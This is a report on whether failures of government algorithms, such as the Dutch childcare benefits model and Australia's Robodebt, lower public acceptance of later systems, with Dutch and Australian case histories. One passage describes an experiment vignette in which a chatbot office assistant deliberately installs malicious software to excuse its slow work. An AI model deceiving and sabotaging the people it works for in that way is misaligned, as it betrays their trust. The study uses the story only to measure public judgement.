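# How failures of one government algorithm shape public acceptance of later AI systems

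## What it means for one failure to affect trust in another system

Governments use algorithms to check benefit claims, raise debts, grade exams and advise judges, and some of these algorithms have done serious harm. According to the law firm Clifford Chance, in *Dutch government fraud scandal leads to record breaking GDPR fine* (2022), the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to profile childcare benefit claimants for fraud and singled out people with dual nationality, and the cabinet resigned over the resulting scandal in January 2021. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised welfare debts from averaged income, and a Royal Commission found it "neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (July 2023). The four nations of the United Kingdom abandoned the statistical grading of school exams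 in August 2020 after evidence that it penalised poorer students, The Next Web reported in *Will the UK's housebuilding algorithm join the government's growing AI graveyard* (2020). Michigan relied on an automated system called MiDAS and wrongly charged tens of thousands of residents with fraud, which Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) cite in *Algorithmic Transference* as an example of failed AI in government. In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score that American judges consult on a defendant's chance of reoffending, wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones.

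The failure of one government algorithm affects trust in another system if it makes people less willing to accept that system, even when the two differ in purpose, builder or technique. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, thinks this sometimes happens. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), it listed public resistance as a potential challenge in almost half of the government AI projects it had reviewed, and attributed the concerns behind that resistance partly to earlier high-profile failures. This judgement is based on case reviews and does not establish how large the effect is.

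### Government algorithms and what it means to accept one

A government algorithm is a computer procedure that a public body uses to make or inform decisions about people. Some are rule-based, meaning that staff write the rules and the computer applies them, as when Robodebt spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Others are risk-scoring models, which use past cases with known outcomes to identify the characteristics associated with fraud or reoffending, then give each new person a score. Officials then look harder at the people who score high. A bad rule gives wrong results for everyone whose case it fits badly, and a lawyer can read it and object. A risk-scoring model can go wrong even if nobody wrote a bad instruction, for example because past investigators looked mainly at one group and so found most of their fraud there.

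Official definitions vary in how they treat this distinction, and Canada's is broad. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, federal departments must follow the same rules for any system that replaces or assists an official's judgement, from a simple rule-based system to generative AI, even where an officer makes the final decision. The rules exclude only mechanical tasks, such as enforcing an age limit of 18 that the regulation itself sets. Robodebt would probably have been covered, because its averaging was not a rule the legislature had set. The scheme broke the income calculation provisions of the Social Security Act, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary from the Australian financial regulator.

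The European Union regulates "AI systems", which include only some algorithms. In *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission counts fraud detection that learns from labelled transactions as AI, but excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. Some older "expert systems", which reason from knowledge that specialists have encoded, also count. By this definition, the Dutch model was AI and Robodebt was not. The Commission said that methods such as logistic regression, a standard technique for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, may fall outside the definition. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* that the law plainly covers logistic regression when an agency uses it to decide who gets benefits.

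There is little reason to expect a claimant to know which kind of system handled the claim, so a failure of one kind may affect public attitudes toward another. Longoni and colleagues themselves classify MiDAS as AI. A survey question about "AI in government" may make one respondent think of Robodebt and another think of a chatbot.

Acceptance is people's willingness to let a public body use a system on them. Researchers measure it in different ways, and the results may not agree. The most common measure is stated trust. In 2025 the OECD asked people how confident they were that government agencies using AI would meet six expectations, including lower costs, fair treatment and human oversight of critical decisions. On average across member countries, 35% were not confident that agencies would meet any of them. Researchers also measure support for adoption, a more specific measure of whether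 people think a particular use is a good idea. When the OECD asked in 2024 about AI that helps to process and approve applications for social programmes, 40% thought it was good for users and 25% did not.

Another measure is what people do. Much laboratory work on algorithms measures reliance, meaning whether a person follows the machine's advice or their own judgment. Longoni and colleagues point out that this fits government badly, because someone claiming unemployment benefit cannot choose a human caseworker over an automated one. The claimant can still choose whether to apply. Application rates can easily diverge from the other measures. A parent who thinks the fraud model is biased may still claim childcare benefit because the rent is due, so trust can fall without a drop in applications. Applications also matter most, because people who don't apply go without money they were entitled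 to.

### How far distrust can travel, and by what route

A spillover is a change in attitudes to one system caused by the failure of another. If a city's model for detecting benefit fraud turns out to have accused thousands of innocent people, the resulting distrust could have several targets.

| Where the distrust lands | Example | What it has in common with the failed model |
|---|---|---|
| The same system | The repaired model, back in use | Owner, purpose, most of the code and data |
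| The same agency | The benefit office's new tool for booking appointments | Owner and managers |
| The same task elsewhere | Another city's model for benefit fraud | Purpose, perhaps supplier or technique |
| Unrelated AI | A hospital's program for reading scans | Little beyond the label "AI" |
| Government as a whole | The tax office, the courts, ministers | The state |

Distrust of the repaired model is a judgement on the system that failed, so it does not count as spillover. Spillover is near when it affects trust in the other city's fraud model, and far when it affects trust in systems with a different task, owner or technique, such as the hospital's. Distrust of the appointment tool counts as far spillover because the tool has a different task, but a person whom the benefit office has wrongly accused may feel that the tool is very close to the model that failed.

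How much a failure affects trust in another system depends on what a person learned from it. They may conclude that algorithms make mistakes and that nobody can argue with them. Longoni and colleagues have this lesson in mind when they attribute the generalising of failures to out-group homogeneity, the tendency to see members of a group one does not belong to as all alike. Someone may instead conclude that this particular office treats claimants as suspects and hides its errors, and would do so without an algorithm. The first lesson lowers trust in another city's fraud model but not in the benefit office's human staff, and the second does the reverse.

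Some evidence supports the institutional route. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude research, cites a Thai study in which trust in the government's AI depended largely on trust in the government overall, and another that found a "trust transfer" between local government, political leaders and the AI-enabled systems they run. The OECD also finds that people who trust their government tend to expect more of its AI. The link is much weaker between countries, and high-trust countries are not necessarily more optimistic about AI. So a scandal that lowers trust in government need not lower acceptance of AI by the same amount. Part of the link between individuals may also exist because some people are more trusting in general.

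A failure can also reduce trust in the people involved without clearly reducing trust in the technology. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), participants judged a technician who succeeded or failed, either with or without AI support. Among the 219 who saw the AI-supported version, failure lowered trust in the technician on all three measures, but the effects on trust in the AI were too small to distinguish from chance. A sample of that size could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will remember a failure involving an algorithm as the algorithm's failure.

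The last route is through officials and politicians, who may grow cautious after a failure regardless of what citizens think, because they fear bad press or lawsuits. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* lists risk aversion among the main obstacles to government AI and describes "over-correction in response to AI incidents, especially ones covered in media". It adds that public servants can themselves develop algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use algorithms that outperform people, often after seeing the algorithms make mistakes.

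Cancelled projects are an unreliable sign of public distrust, and cancellations that come close together may have separate causes. Within a few weeks in August 2020, the British government scrapped an algorithm used in visa applications, England gave up its exam model, and the press revealed that about 20 local councils had stopped using an algorithm to detect welfare fraud. According to The Next Web's chronology, the visa algorithm went first, on 7 August, following allegations of racial bias, so England's retreat on exams cannot explain it. Some of the councils may have acted before the news about them came out that month. Carnegie UK's *New government technologies need more scrutiny* (2022) presents research on 61 cancelled government projects in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and Europe. Writing in The MJ, a magazine for British local government, the researchers reported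 that reasons for cancelling varied and overlapped, and that some public bodies had found their systems less useful than expected.

These routes should have different effects. If people have drawn a lesson about technology, they should also distrust a bank's or a hospital's AI, but not the agency's caseworkers. If the lesson is about the institution, their distrust should extend to the caseworkers but not to the bank. If only officials have changed their minds, projects will stop but public opinion in polls will not change. In a real scandal, all three probably happen at once, and nobody can tell from the headlines how much each contributes.

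### When a failure is evidence about another system

Spillover can be reasonable, because systems can share a cause of failure, and then news about one is real information about the others. Sometimes, though, it is a mistake, and a sensible person would judge each system on its own record.

An invented example makes this exact. Suppose that a government checks its algorithms before using them, and that citizens do not know how good the checks are. If the checks are weak, 40% of the systems that pass are seriously flawed; if they are good, 10% are. Either is equally likely. A citizen who knows nothing else should put the chance that some system B is flawed at

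(0.5 × 40%) + (0.5 × 10%) = 25%.

Now system A, which went through the same checks, proves to be seriously flawed. That would happen often under weak checks and seldom under good ones, so it counts towards the checks being weak. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new chance of weak checks as

(0.5 × 40%) ÷ 25% = 80%.

The chance that B is flawed becomes

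(0.8 × 40%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 34%.

Nobody has learned anything about B directly. The figure has moved from 25% to 34% only because A's failure is informative about the checks, and the checks bear on B. If B went through unrelated checks, run by people with no connection to A's, the chance stays at 25%. (The sums assume that, once the quality of the checks is known, one system's flaws have no further bearing on another's.)

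In this example, a success should change people's expectations less than a failure does. Had A proved sound, B's chance of being flawed would have dropped only to 22%, so a citizen who reacts more strongly to failures than to successes is not necessarily being unfair. However many systems fail, the chance that the next one is flawed cannot exceed 40%, the rate under weak checks. A citizen who concludes from A's failure that B is more likely flawed than not is therefore overestimating the risk.

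How the citizen learns of a failure also matters. The calculation above assumes that someone picked A in advance and examined it, but newspapers report failures and pass over systems that run quietly. Longoni and colleagues cite a count of over 370 press-reported incidents with AI and algorithms in three years, 140 of them in government. If ten systems went through the same checks and the citizen learns only that at least one was flawed, this is much weaker evidence that the checks are poor, because at least one of the ten would probably be flawed even under good checks. The chance that an eleventh system is flawed then rises from 25% to about 28%.

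A failure can also lead the government to improve its checks. If it responds to A by replacing weak checks with good ones, a system that passes the new checks has a 10% chance of being flawed, which is lower than anyone would have estimated before the scandal. People who distrust that later system because of A are judging it by checks the government has since replaced.

Government AI systems often have little in common. Longoni and colleagues note that American agencies either build their own systems or buy them from various contractors, so the systems are unlikely to resemble one another. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, which covers 200 uses across 11 functions of government, found long-standing rule-based systems, selective use of machine learning and only a little generative AI, with tools often introduced piecemeal and without any overarching governance. Where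 no common body checks these systems, one agency's failure can't be evidence that such a body is failing, but if serious checking is generally absent, a failure anywhere is a reason to suspect systems elsewhere.

Canada's directive binds about 97 federal institutions to the same requirements, including an impact assessment, so if a system that had met them failed, that would be evidence about the others that had met them. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt, as are systems that date from before April 2020 and have not changed significantly since. A failure in an exempt system would be much weaker evidence about the systems the directive covers.

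The cause of the failure also matters. In the Dutch case, the data protection authority objected that tax inspectors had kept records of people's second nationality and used them to choose whom to investigate, as DutchNews reported in *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021). That is a good reason to worry about other systems that use the same records, or about what else the tax office does with personal data, but it gives people little reason to worry about a program that reads scans.

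Distrust of a second system can be warranted, excessive or too small, and the size of the drop in trust doesn't show which. In the invented example, a citizen who moves from 25% to 34% has it right, one who jumps to 60% has overreacted, and one who stays at 25% has ignored evidence. Overreaction gets most of the attention because research on algorithm aversion has found that a few visible errors can lower trust more than they should. People can also react too slowly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 participants work with one simulated AI on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with its accuracy fixed separately for each task. Within a task, participants revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but at only about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. At that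 rate, the citizen in the example would move from 25% to between 29% and 30%. Yet participants also carried expectations into the next task before seeing the AI perform it. For every 10 points higher that someone rated the AI at the end of one task, they began the next expecting 3 to 4 points more.

### What a causal claim needs

Whether a failure caused a drop in trust is a separate question from whether the drop is warranted. The claim that Robodebt lowered trust in a later system means that trust in that system would have been higher if Robodebt had never happened. Researchers cannot observe an Australia without Robodebt, so they have to compare the affected people or places with similar ones that experienced no failure.

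Experiments can create a no-failure control group by assigning participants at random. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) gave participants a short story about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind with its work. In the other, which the control group read, it downloaded ordinary software by the standard procedure, with little consequence. Participants then rated the assistant and assistants of that kind in general. Because the stories were assigned at random, a difference in how the two groups rated chatbots in general, beyond what chance would produce, must come from the misdeed. Without the control group, a low rating would be impossible to interpret, because people might already have thought poorly of chatbots.

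Comparing responses to a failed algorithm and a failed human can show that people generalise more from the algorithm, which is what Longoni and colleagues set out to test. The comparison alone does not show how far trust fell. It can also mislead if people already expected more errors from algorithms, so the team controlled for those expectations in its second study.

Scandals can't be randomly assigned to countries, so the nearest substitute is to compare changes in trust. Suppose trust in government algorithms falls from 50% to 42% in a country after a scandal, and from 50% to 45% over the same years in similar countries without one. The scandal then accounts for at most about 3 of the 8 points, provided that trust would otherwise have changed by the same amount in all the countries. That assumption is hard to defend for the real cases. The Dutch cabinet resigned during the pandemic, and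 the Robodebt commission reported in July 2023, months after ChatGPT's release, when opinions about AI were shifting everywhere. News also crosses borders, so people in the comparison countries will have heard about the scandal too, and the more it lowered their trust, the smaller its effect at home will appear. The biggest problem is that the comparison needs a measurement from before the failure. The OECD added its question about government use of AI in 2025, when all five of the failures described above were already public knowledge.

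## The Netherlands after the childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands has an unusually full record of what happened to other government algorithms after one of them failed. Since the childcare benefits scandal became national news in 2019, Dutch public bodies have stopped using five more systems that picked people out for closer attention: a national system for detecting welfare fraud, two cities' welfare models, a risk profile for student grants and a reoffending score in the probation service. The dates and stated reasons only partly support the conclusion that the first failure led public bodies to stop using the other systems.

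### What the model did to parents, and what the law did

The tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and adjusted the amount once it knew a parent's actual income and childcare hours. From 2013 it ran applications through a risk-scoring model, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand without seeing what had raised the score. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so two parents with otherwise identical applications could face different chances of a check. Inspectors also used nationality outside the model when they looked for organised fraud.

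A check could do serious harm because the rules were harsh. Until 2019 the tax authority, backed by the highest administrative court, reclaimed a whole year's benefit from parents who could not show that they had paid their own small share of the costs. Debts could run to tens of thousands of euros. In 2022, partly because of the scandal, the government set up a state commission on discrimination and racism, the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme. Its *Principes voor profilering* (2026) links the severity of the rules to a broader definition of "fraud" adopted in 2013. The Council of State, which advises on legislation, had wanted to limit the word to deception where intent could be presumed. The cabinet instead included any culpable failure to supply information, so a parent who filled in a form wrongly could count as a fraudster. That same year, after an uproar over benefit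 fraud by criminal gangs, the junior finance minister announced that applicants with a raised fraud risk would get no advance payment.

Officials added to the damage by working on the principle of "high benefit, high risk", which hit the poorest parents hardest because they were entitled to the most money. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an official watchdog, found that parents had little or no access to their own files, and that several kinds of check had picked out parents of non-Dutch origin considerably more often than other parents.

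Nobody has quantified the model's share of the harm, but it mainly affected which families suffered. The law and the officials who applied it had more to do with how severely they suffered. Under a milder law, the same model would still have led to more checks on parents without Dutch nationality, which would have been discrimination, but few of them would have been ruined. Under the same law with random checks, the families caught would have fared about as badly, but fewer of them would have been migrants.

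Nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, faced false accusations of fraud over six years, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Counts vary because the compensation scheme also covers parents who were harmed by the harsh rules but never accused. The cabinet resigned in January 2021, a month after a parliamentary committee published its findings, titled "Unprecedented injustice". *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), the report of a fuller parliamentary inquiry, followed in February 2024. It blamed parliament, government and the courts, and described how attitudes and language had hardened towards benefit claimants and people with a migration background.

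The inquiry's account gives Dutch citizens more reason to distrust the benefits system than to distrust software. Other accounts give the software a bigger part. Lighthouse Reports wrote in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that an algorithm "played a leading role" in the scandal. People who learned of the scandal from accounts like this would probably be quicker to distrust other algorithms.

### From SyRI to the algorithm register

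SyRI ("system risk indication") combined records from several public bodies, including tax, benefits and housing data, to produce lists of people worth investigating for fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind it, and the government did not appeal. The judges held that the legislation breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, because nobody outside the government could see or verify how the system reached its results. Their ruling did not depend on finding that SyRI had accused anyone wrongly.

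In 2018, before the childcare affair was national news, civil-rights groups and a trade union started the case that led to this ruling. The scandal therefore cannot have caused the lawsuit, though the ruling often appears in lists of the scandal's consequences. It may have made ministers less inclined to appeal.

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank welfare recipients for investigation. Pulitzer Center describes it as biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch, and Lighthouse Reports found that it used data on recipients' clothing and command of Dutch. Rotterdam paused the model in 2021 after criticism from the city's own audit office, although the Pulitzer Center article credits Lighthouse Reports' 2023 investigation with forcing the suspension. The childcare benefits scandal had brought down the cabinet that same year and may well have made the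 city quicker to act, but the audit office was objecting to faults in Rotterdam's own model.

Change came more slowly at DUO, the agency that pays student grants. Students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and DUO used a simple risk profile to choose whom to check for false addresses. Staff had written the profile's rules, which included age, type of education and distance from the parental home. The rules did not include nationality, but journalists revealed in 2023 that students with a migration background were still more likely to be checked. According to *'Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude'* (2026), an article in Advalvas, the newspaper of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, the affair led to a cabinet apology, repaid fines and compensation. DUO had kept using the profile for more than two years after the cabinet resigned over a similar failure at the tax authority,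 which suggests that the scandal had not made officials wary of profiling in general.

As part of a broader effort to be more open, the government launched a public register in December 2022 in which agencies describe the algorithms they use. Registration is still largely voluntary, and agencies classify their own systems. The Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme counted 1,392 entries in March 2026, of which agencies had labelled 38 as high-risk. The data protection authority complained that many municipal organisations had registered nothing, and that a large share of municipal entries concerned office tasks such as handling email or blacking out names in documents. Citizens who want to know whether a new fraud model resembles the old one will often find no entry for it.

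### Amsterdam builds a fair model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. It had a different owner, data and method from the tax authority's algorithm, and its builders were trying to avoid the earlier mistakes. "We've learned from the things that happened before us," said Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city. If distrust from the scandal could cause a carefully designed successor to fail, that effect should have appeared with Smart Check.

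Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was to take over choosing whom to investigate. The city hoped for fewer, better-aimed investigations and projected that the system would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection. People would still make the decisions. The city's register entry, *Researchworthiness*, described a procedure in which one enforcement officer reviewed each flagged application, a second investigated it, and an employee of another department decided.

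Amsterdam's model used 15 data points, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of known addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates a score largely by adding up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so a caseworker can see what raised it. The tax authority's system had used nationality and had not explained its scores.

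Leaving out nationality does not guarantee equal treatment, because the remaining data may differ between groups. The model was also trained on 3,400 past investigations and could have picked up any bias in them. The city therefore set a standard that wrongful investigations should fall equally on different groups. The first model failed this standard badly in May 2022.

The team responded by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others when the model learned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators had found serious errors in 50 of 100 applications from people with a non-Western nationality and in 20 of 100 from people with a Western one. If each application with errors counts as half a case in the first group and as two cases in the second, the error rates become 25 out of 75 and 40 out of 120. Both equal one third, so the model no longer learns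 that one group errs more often. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in this direction, and in the next tests the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at equal rates.

The city also did something that few agencies do and tested its caseworkers for bias in the same way.

| Who did the flagging | Whom they or it wrongly flagged more often | Accuracy against caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women | – |
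| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch nationals and men; people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one | – |
| Reweighted model, internal tests | No difference between Dutch and non-Dutch nationals | 20% better |
| Reweighted model, live pilot in 2023 | Dutch nationals and women; also applicants with children | No better |

In the pilot, which ran from April to July 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications that caseworkers also reviewed. It flagged more people than the caseworkers did, although it was meant to flag fewer. The bias had also returned, in the opposite direction. Reweighting changes what a model learns from old cases but does not guarantee the same balance among new applicants. Lighthouse Reports also found a bias against applicants with children, which the city had not tested for.

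In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council that he had decided to stop the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the project was finally shelved in autumn 2024. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. The city last edited Smart Check's register entry in September 2025. The entry lists the system as out of use, but still describes the model as fairer and more accurate than the staff and gives no pilot results.

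### What the welfare recipients objected to

The most important council here was the Participation Council, 15 people who advise the city on behalf of benefit recipients. City employees presented the plan to it in the autumn of 2021 and held two more meetings. Members won some changes, including fewer variables and the removal of age, but then stopped cooperating. In a March 2022 letter, they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. They also called it disproportionate, because only about 3% of applications are fraudulent.

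Some arithmetic supports that last objection. About 30 of every 1,000 applications would be fraudulent. A model that caught 24 of them and wrongly flagged one in ten of the other 970 applicants would flag 121 people, 97 of whom had committed no fraud. These error rates are invented, and Smart Check looked for serious errors of every kind, which are more common than fraud, so a larger share of its flags would have been correct. But even with a good, unbiased model, the share of wrong flags rises as the offence gets rarer.

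The grounds that Pulitzer Center reports from the letter do not include the childcare scandal. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, did mention a scandal when he explained the members' resistance: "They were very scared there was going to be another scandal." He also thought they were too emotional about the benefits system ever to agree. Advocates for benefit recipients gave different reasons. They expected the system to make errors that would be hard to correct, and Henk Kroon of the Amsterdam Welfare Association feared that officials would hide "behind digital walls".

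Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said that the council had distrusted Smart Check from the start, before anyone had test results. This distrust seems to have carried over from earlier events, possibly from before the childcare affair. Van der Vliet helped to found a group for women on welfare in the late 1970s. In 1984 the case of Albine Grumböck became a national scandal. An employee of the local welfare office, who was also her neighbour, had secretly watched her home and recorded a male friend's visits, and the office had cut her benefits. No computer was involved, but a person who remembers the case has grounds to distrust a new fraud check, whether or not it uses an algorithm.

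### Old distrust and new faults

The order of events helps to separate opposition based on inherited distrust from opposition to the system's own faults. The distrust was present throughout but did not stop the project. By March 2022 the city had heard all of the Participation Council's objections, and it continued for another 20 months. The pilot then showed that the model was biased and no better than the staff, and these faults led the city to stop within months.

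The scandal may still have affected how officials reacted to those faults. De Koning and others on the team did not think the results justified scrapping Smart Check. They wanted perhaps 12 more months to improve it, but knew it would be hard to persuade others to agree. Groot Wassink later said that he would have found a pilot with "enormous bias" very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. A local politician had unusually good reason to expect such criticism after a cabinet had fallen over discrimination in fraud checks, and the team might have been given the extra time if the scandal had not happened.

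Amsterdam's decision to drop Smart Check was not a case of algorithm aversion, because the city had good reason to drop it whatever people felt about algorithms. In the live pilot, the system was biased, was no more accurate than caseworkers, and flagged more people. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found the decision hard to accept because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had shown to be biased. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human agents. Their complaint has some merit, since Amsterdam has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

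The participants drew very different lessons. Bodaar thought the city had perhaps started with too complicated a system, and that it was too early to use AI on welfare applicants. "Niente, zero, nada," he said of trying again. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, objected that the city had worked through its protocols without first debating whether profiling was justified. She and some of her colleagues also wondered what else the money could have bought. Van der Vliet was not surprised by the result and said her group had always considered the existing system discriminatory too.

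Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally, thought Amsterdam had used every tool that experts in responsible AI recommend, but on something that was "fundamentally a bad idea". He had also warned that reweighting might balance the treatment of migrants as a whole and still leave migrant women worse off. Yet he asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare and had not applied. He therefore distrusts any model that treats citizens as suspects, whoever owns it, but not one that would look for people to help.

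### The argument in 2026

In February 2026 the justice inspectorate reported on OxRec, a tool that the probation service used about 44,000 times a year to estimate the risk of reoffending. According to the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, inspectors found software errors, outdated figures and variables that could disadvantage people with a migration background. The probation service immediately stopped using OxRec. It had received warnings about discrimination in 2020, while the childcare scandal was in the news, but had taken no concrete measures for years.

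Six years after the scandal broke, the tax authority at its centre was still working out which of its other tools were lawful. It has been under intensified supervision since 2024. In February 2026 the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2026), assessed the tax authority's plan to test all of its automated selection tools against the law, and said it would watch closely whether the tax authority set aside enough staff and expertise. The tools with the greatest potential risks are due to be tested first, by the end of 2026.

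On 7 May the state commission called for an end to all current uses of data-driven profiling by the government. It argued that agencies should check people at random or check everyone. If the government insisted on profiling, it would have to show beforehand that the method was suitable, effective and non-discriminatory. Beyond the childcare case, the commission cited DUO and OxRec, weak evidence that profiling works better than random checks, and models that learn from records of earlier selective enforcement. It also noted that the same groups keep coming under suspicion, and cited research in which people who repeatedly experienced discrimination had less trust in institutions. That is a correlation, but it fits the idea that repeated failures further reduce trust among the people affected.

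Like De Zwart, the commission did not reject all data analysis. It favours collecting data on ethnicity and other characteristics, with people's consent, to measure inequality. In its final report on 8 June, it again recommended ending the profiling of citizens (NL Times, *State commission*, 2026). A week later, Amnesty International demanded a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government (van Trigt, *Amnesty International*, 2026).

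Sandra Beckerman of the Socialist Party proposed a motion to carry out the commission's advice, and in the debate she referred to benefits, DUO's checks and police work (Tweede Kamer, *Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten*). The interior minister called the motion premature because the cabinet had not yet responded to the commission. The motion failed on 16 June, with only six parties voting for it (Tweede Kamer, *Stemmingen moties Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten*, 2026). Some of those who voted against it may have wanted to wait for the cabinet's response, so the vote is weak evidence that they approve of profiling.

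Five years after the cabinet fell, Dutch agencies still profile citizens and intend to continue. In a letter of 12 June, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties (2026) called risk selection valuable for fast and efficient services and promised stronger safeguards. It relied on a small study in which agencies reported that an employee always examined a case before any decision with legal effect, though the study also found that testing for discrimination was not yet routine. DUO is also building a new system to detect misuse of student grants, and the education minister has promised an independent check before it goes into use.

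In October, *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the benefits agency UWV had fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly, according to an internal analysis that its board had had since December. Risk models are used for selection, which happens before fining. If UWV proposes a fraud model next year and claimants object, the childcare algorithm will be only one of several possible reasons.

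### What a sequence of events can show about cause

The SyRI lawsuit came too early for the scandal to have caused it, and the years of delay at DUO and the probation service show that no general retreat from profiling followed the cabinet's fall. Records from the time do link the scandal to a few later decisions. The government gave it as one reason for setting up the state commission, and Amsterdam's officials said they had designed Smart Check with past failures in mind. These links show that the scandal changed what officials examined and what politicians argued about, but they provide much less evidence about whether ordinary people became less willing to accept other systems.

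A scandal leads people to examine other systems more closely. Journalists request code, auditors test for bias and regulators open investigations, and they find faults that were already there. Opposition that then grows may be a response to each system's own faults, but it is hard to distinguish from distrust spreading from one system to the next. A sound system that failed to win acceptance because an earlier one had gone wrong would be evidence of spreading distrust. None of the five stopped systems meets that test, since a court, an auditor, journalists, inspectors or the owner's own tests had found something wrong with each.

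These events also don't measure public acceptance. Judges, officials and politicians made nearly all the decisions, and the Participation Council had 15 members in a city with about 35,000 people on welfare. Most citizens had no chance to react, because the agencies in the government's study did not tell people when risk selection had been used in their case. Trust in the Dutch government fell during 2020 and 2021, but this was also during the pandemic.

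A comparison with a country that had no scandal would have to account for how persistently Dutch journalists have investigated these systems. The scandal may also have led some cities that considered a fraud model after 2021 to drop the idea before writing anything down, and the comparison would miss those cases.

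## Australia after the Robodebt welfare debts

Australians have adapted the name Robodebt to label later government algorithms. In 2026 an MP asked whether the government's reforms to home care were "robo aged care", and a news site ran the headline "Robodebt encore?" about a disability bill. The label shows that critics had the earlier failure in mind, which is often hard to establish in the Dutch cases. Their reasons for objecting are less clear, because a critic may use the label to point out a real similarity, to strengthen the criticism by invoking the scandal, or both.

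### How averaging turned correct payments into debts

Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and searched for people whom the welfare system had overpaid. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depended on it. According to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, the Department of Human Services took people's yearly earnings from tax office data and averaged them.

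Suppose that someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, and lives on benefits for the second half. Averaging gives

A$26,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = A$1,000 per fortnight,

although the person really earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. Now assume an invented benefit of A$600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. While out of work, the person correctly received the full A$600. On an income of A$1,000, the entitlement would have been only

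A$600 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$200) = A$200.

The calculation therefore shows an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, and the person gets a bill for A$5,200 while owing nothing.

Averaging income is reliable only for people who earn about the same all year. It gives wrong results for casual workers and anyone who loses a job partway through the year, the people most likely to need benefits for a few months.

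Robodebt's serious fault was to treat average income as proof, though a mismatch between yearly and fortnightly figures can still be a good reason to ask someone for payslips. In a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission, called averaging "patently unreliable" as a way to determine entitlement without other evidence. Holmes had expected to explain how a government scheme came to use such a method, and was startled by the "myriad of other ways" in which Robodebt had failed the public.

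The Robodebt scheme raised debts against more than 400,000 people, according to *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* by the independent MP Kate Chaney (2026). The Australian Greens' *Robodebt* puts the number affected at 453,000 and cites the Royal Commission's estimate that the scheme, which was meant to save money, cost the government a net A$565 million. AAP News reported in *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* that some people went hungry or died by suicide as a result of the scheme.

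Compensation has taken most of a decade. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised that June, according to APRA. A further settlement is due to pay about 125,000 people a total of A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each, before the end of 2026. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that parliament passed a law in September 2026 to protect these payments from tax and income tests.

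The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations. In its response, the Australian Government counted 56 and accepted all of them, at least in principle. It also acknowledged that checks and balances should have stopped the scheme long before the Federal Court found it unlawful. Robodebt is therefore much stronger evidence about how the government of the time checked its own programmes than about computers.

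### Why people cite a rule-based system against AI

Robodebt did not use machine learning. People chose its rule, which a clerk could have applied with a calculator. The scheme therefore provides no evidence about whether a model trained on data would judge claims accurately.

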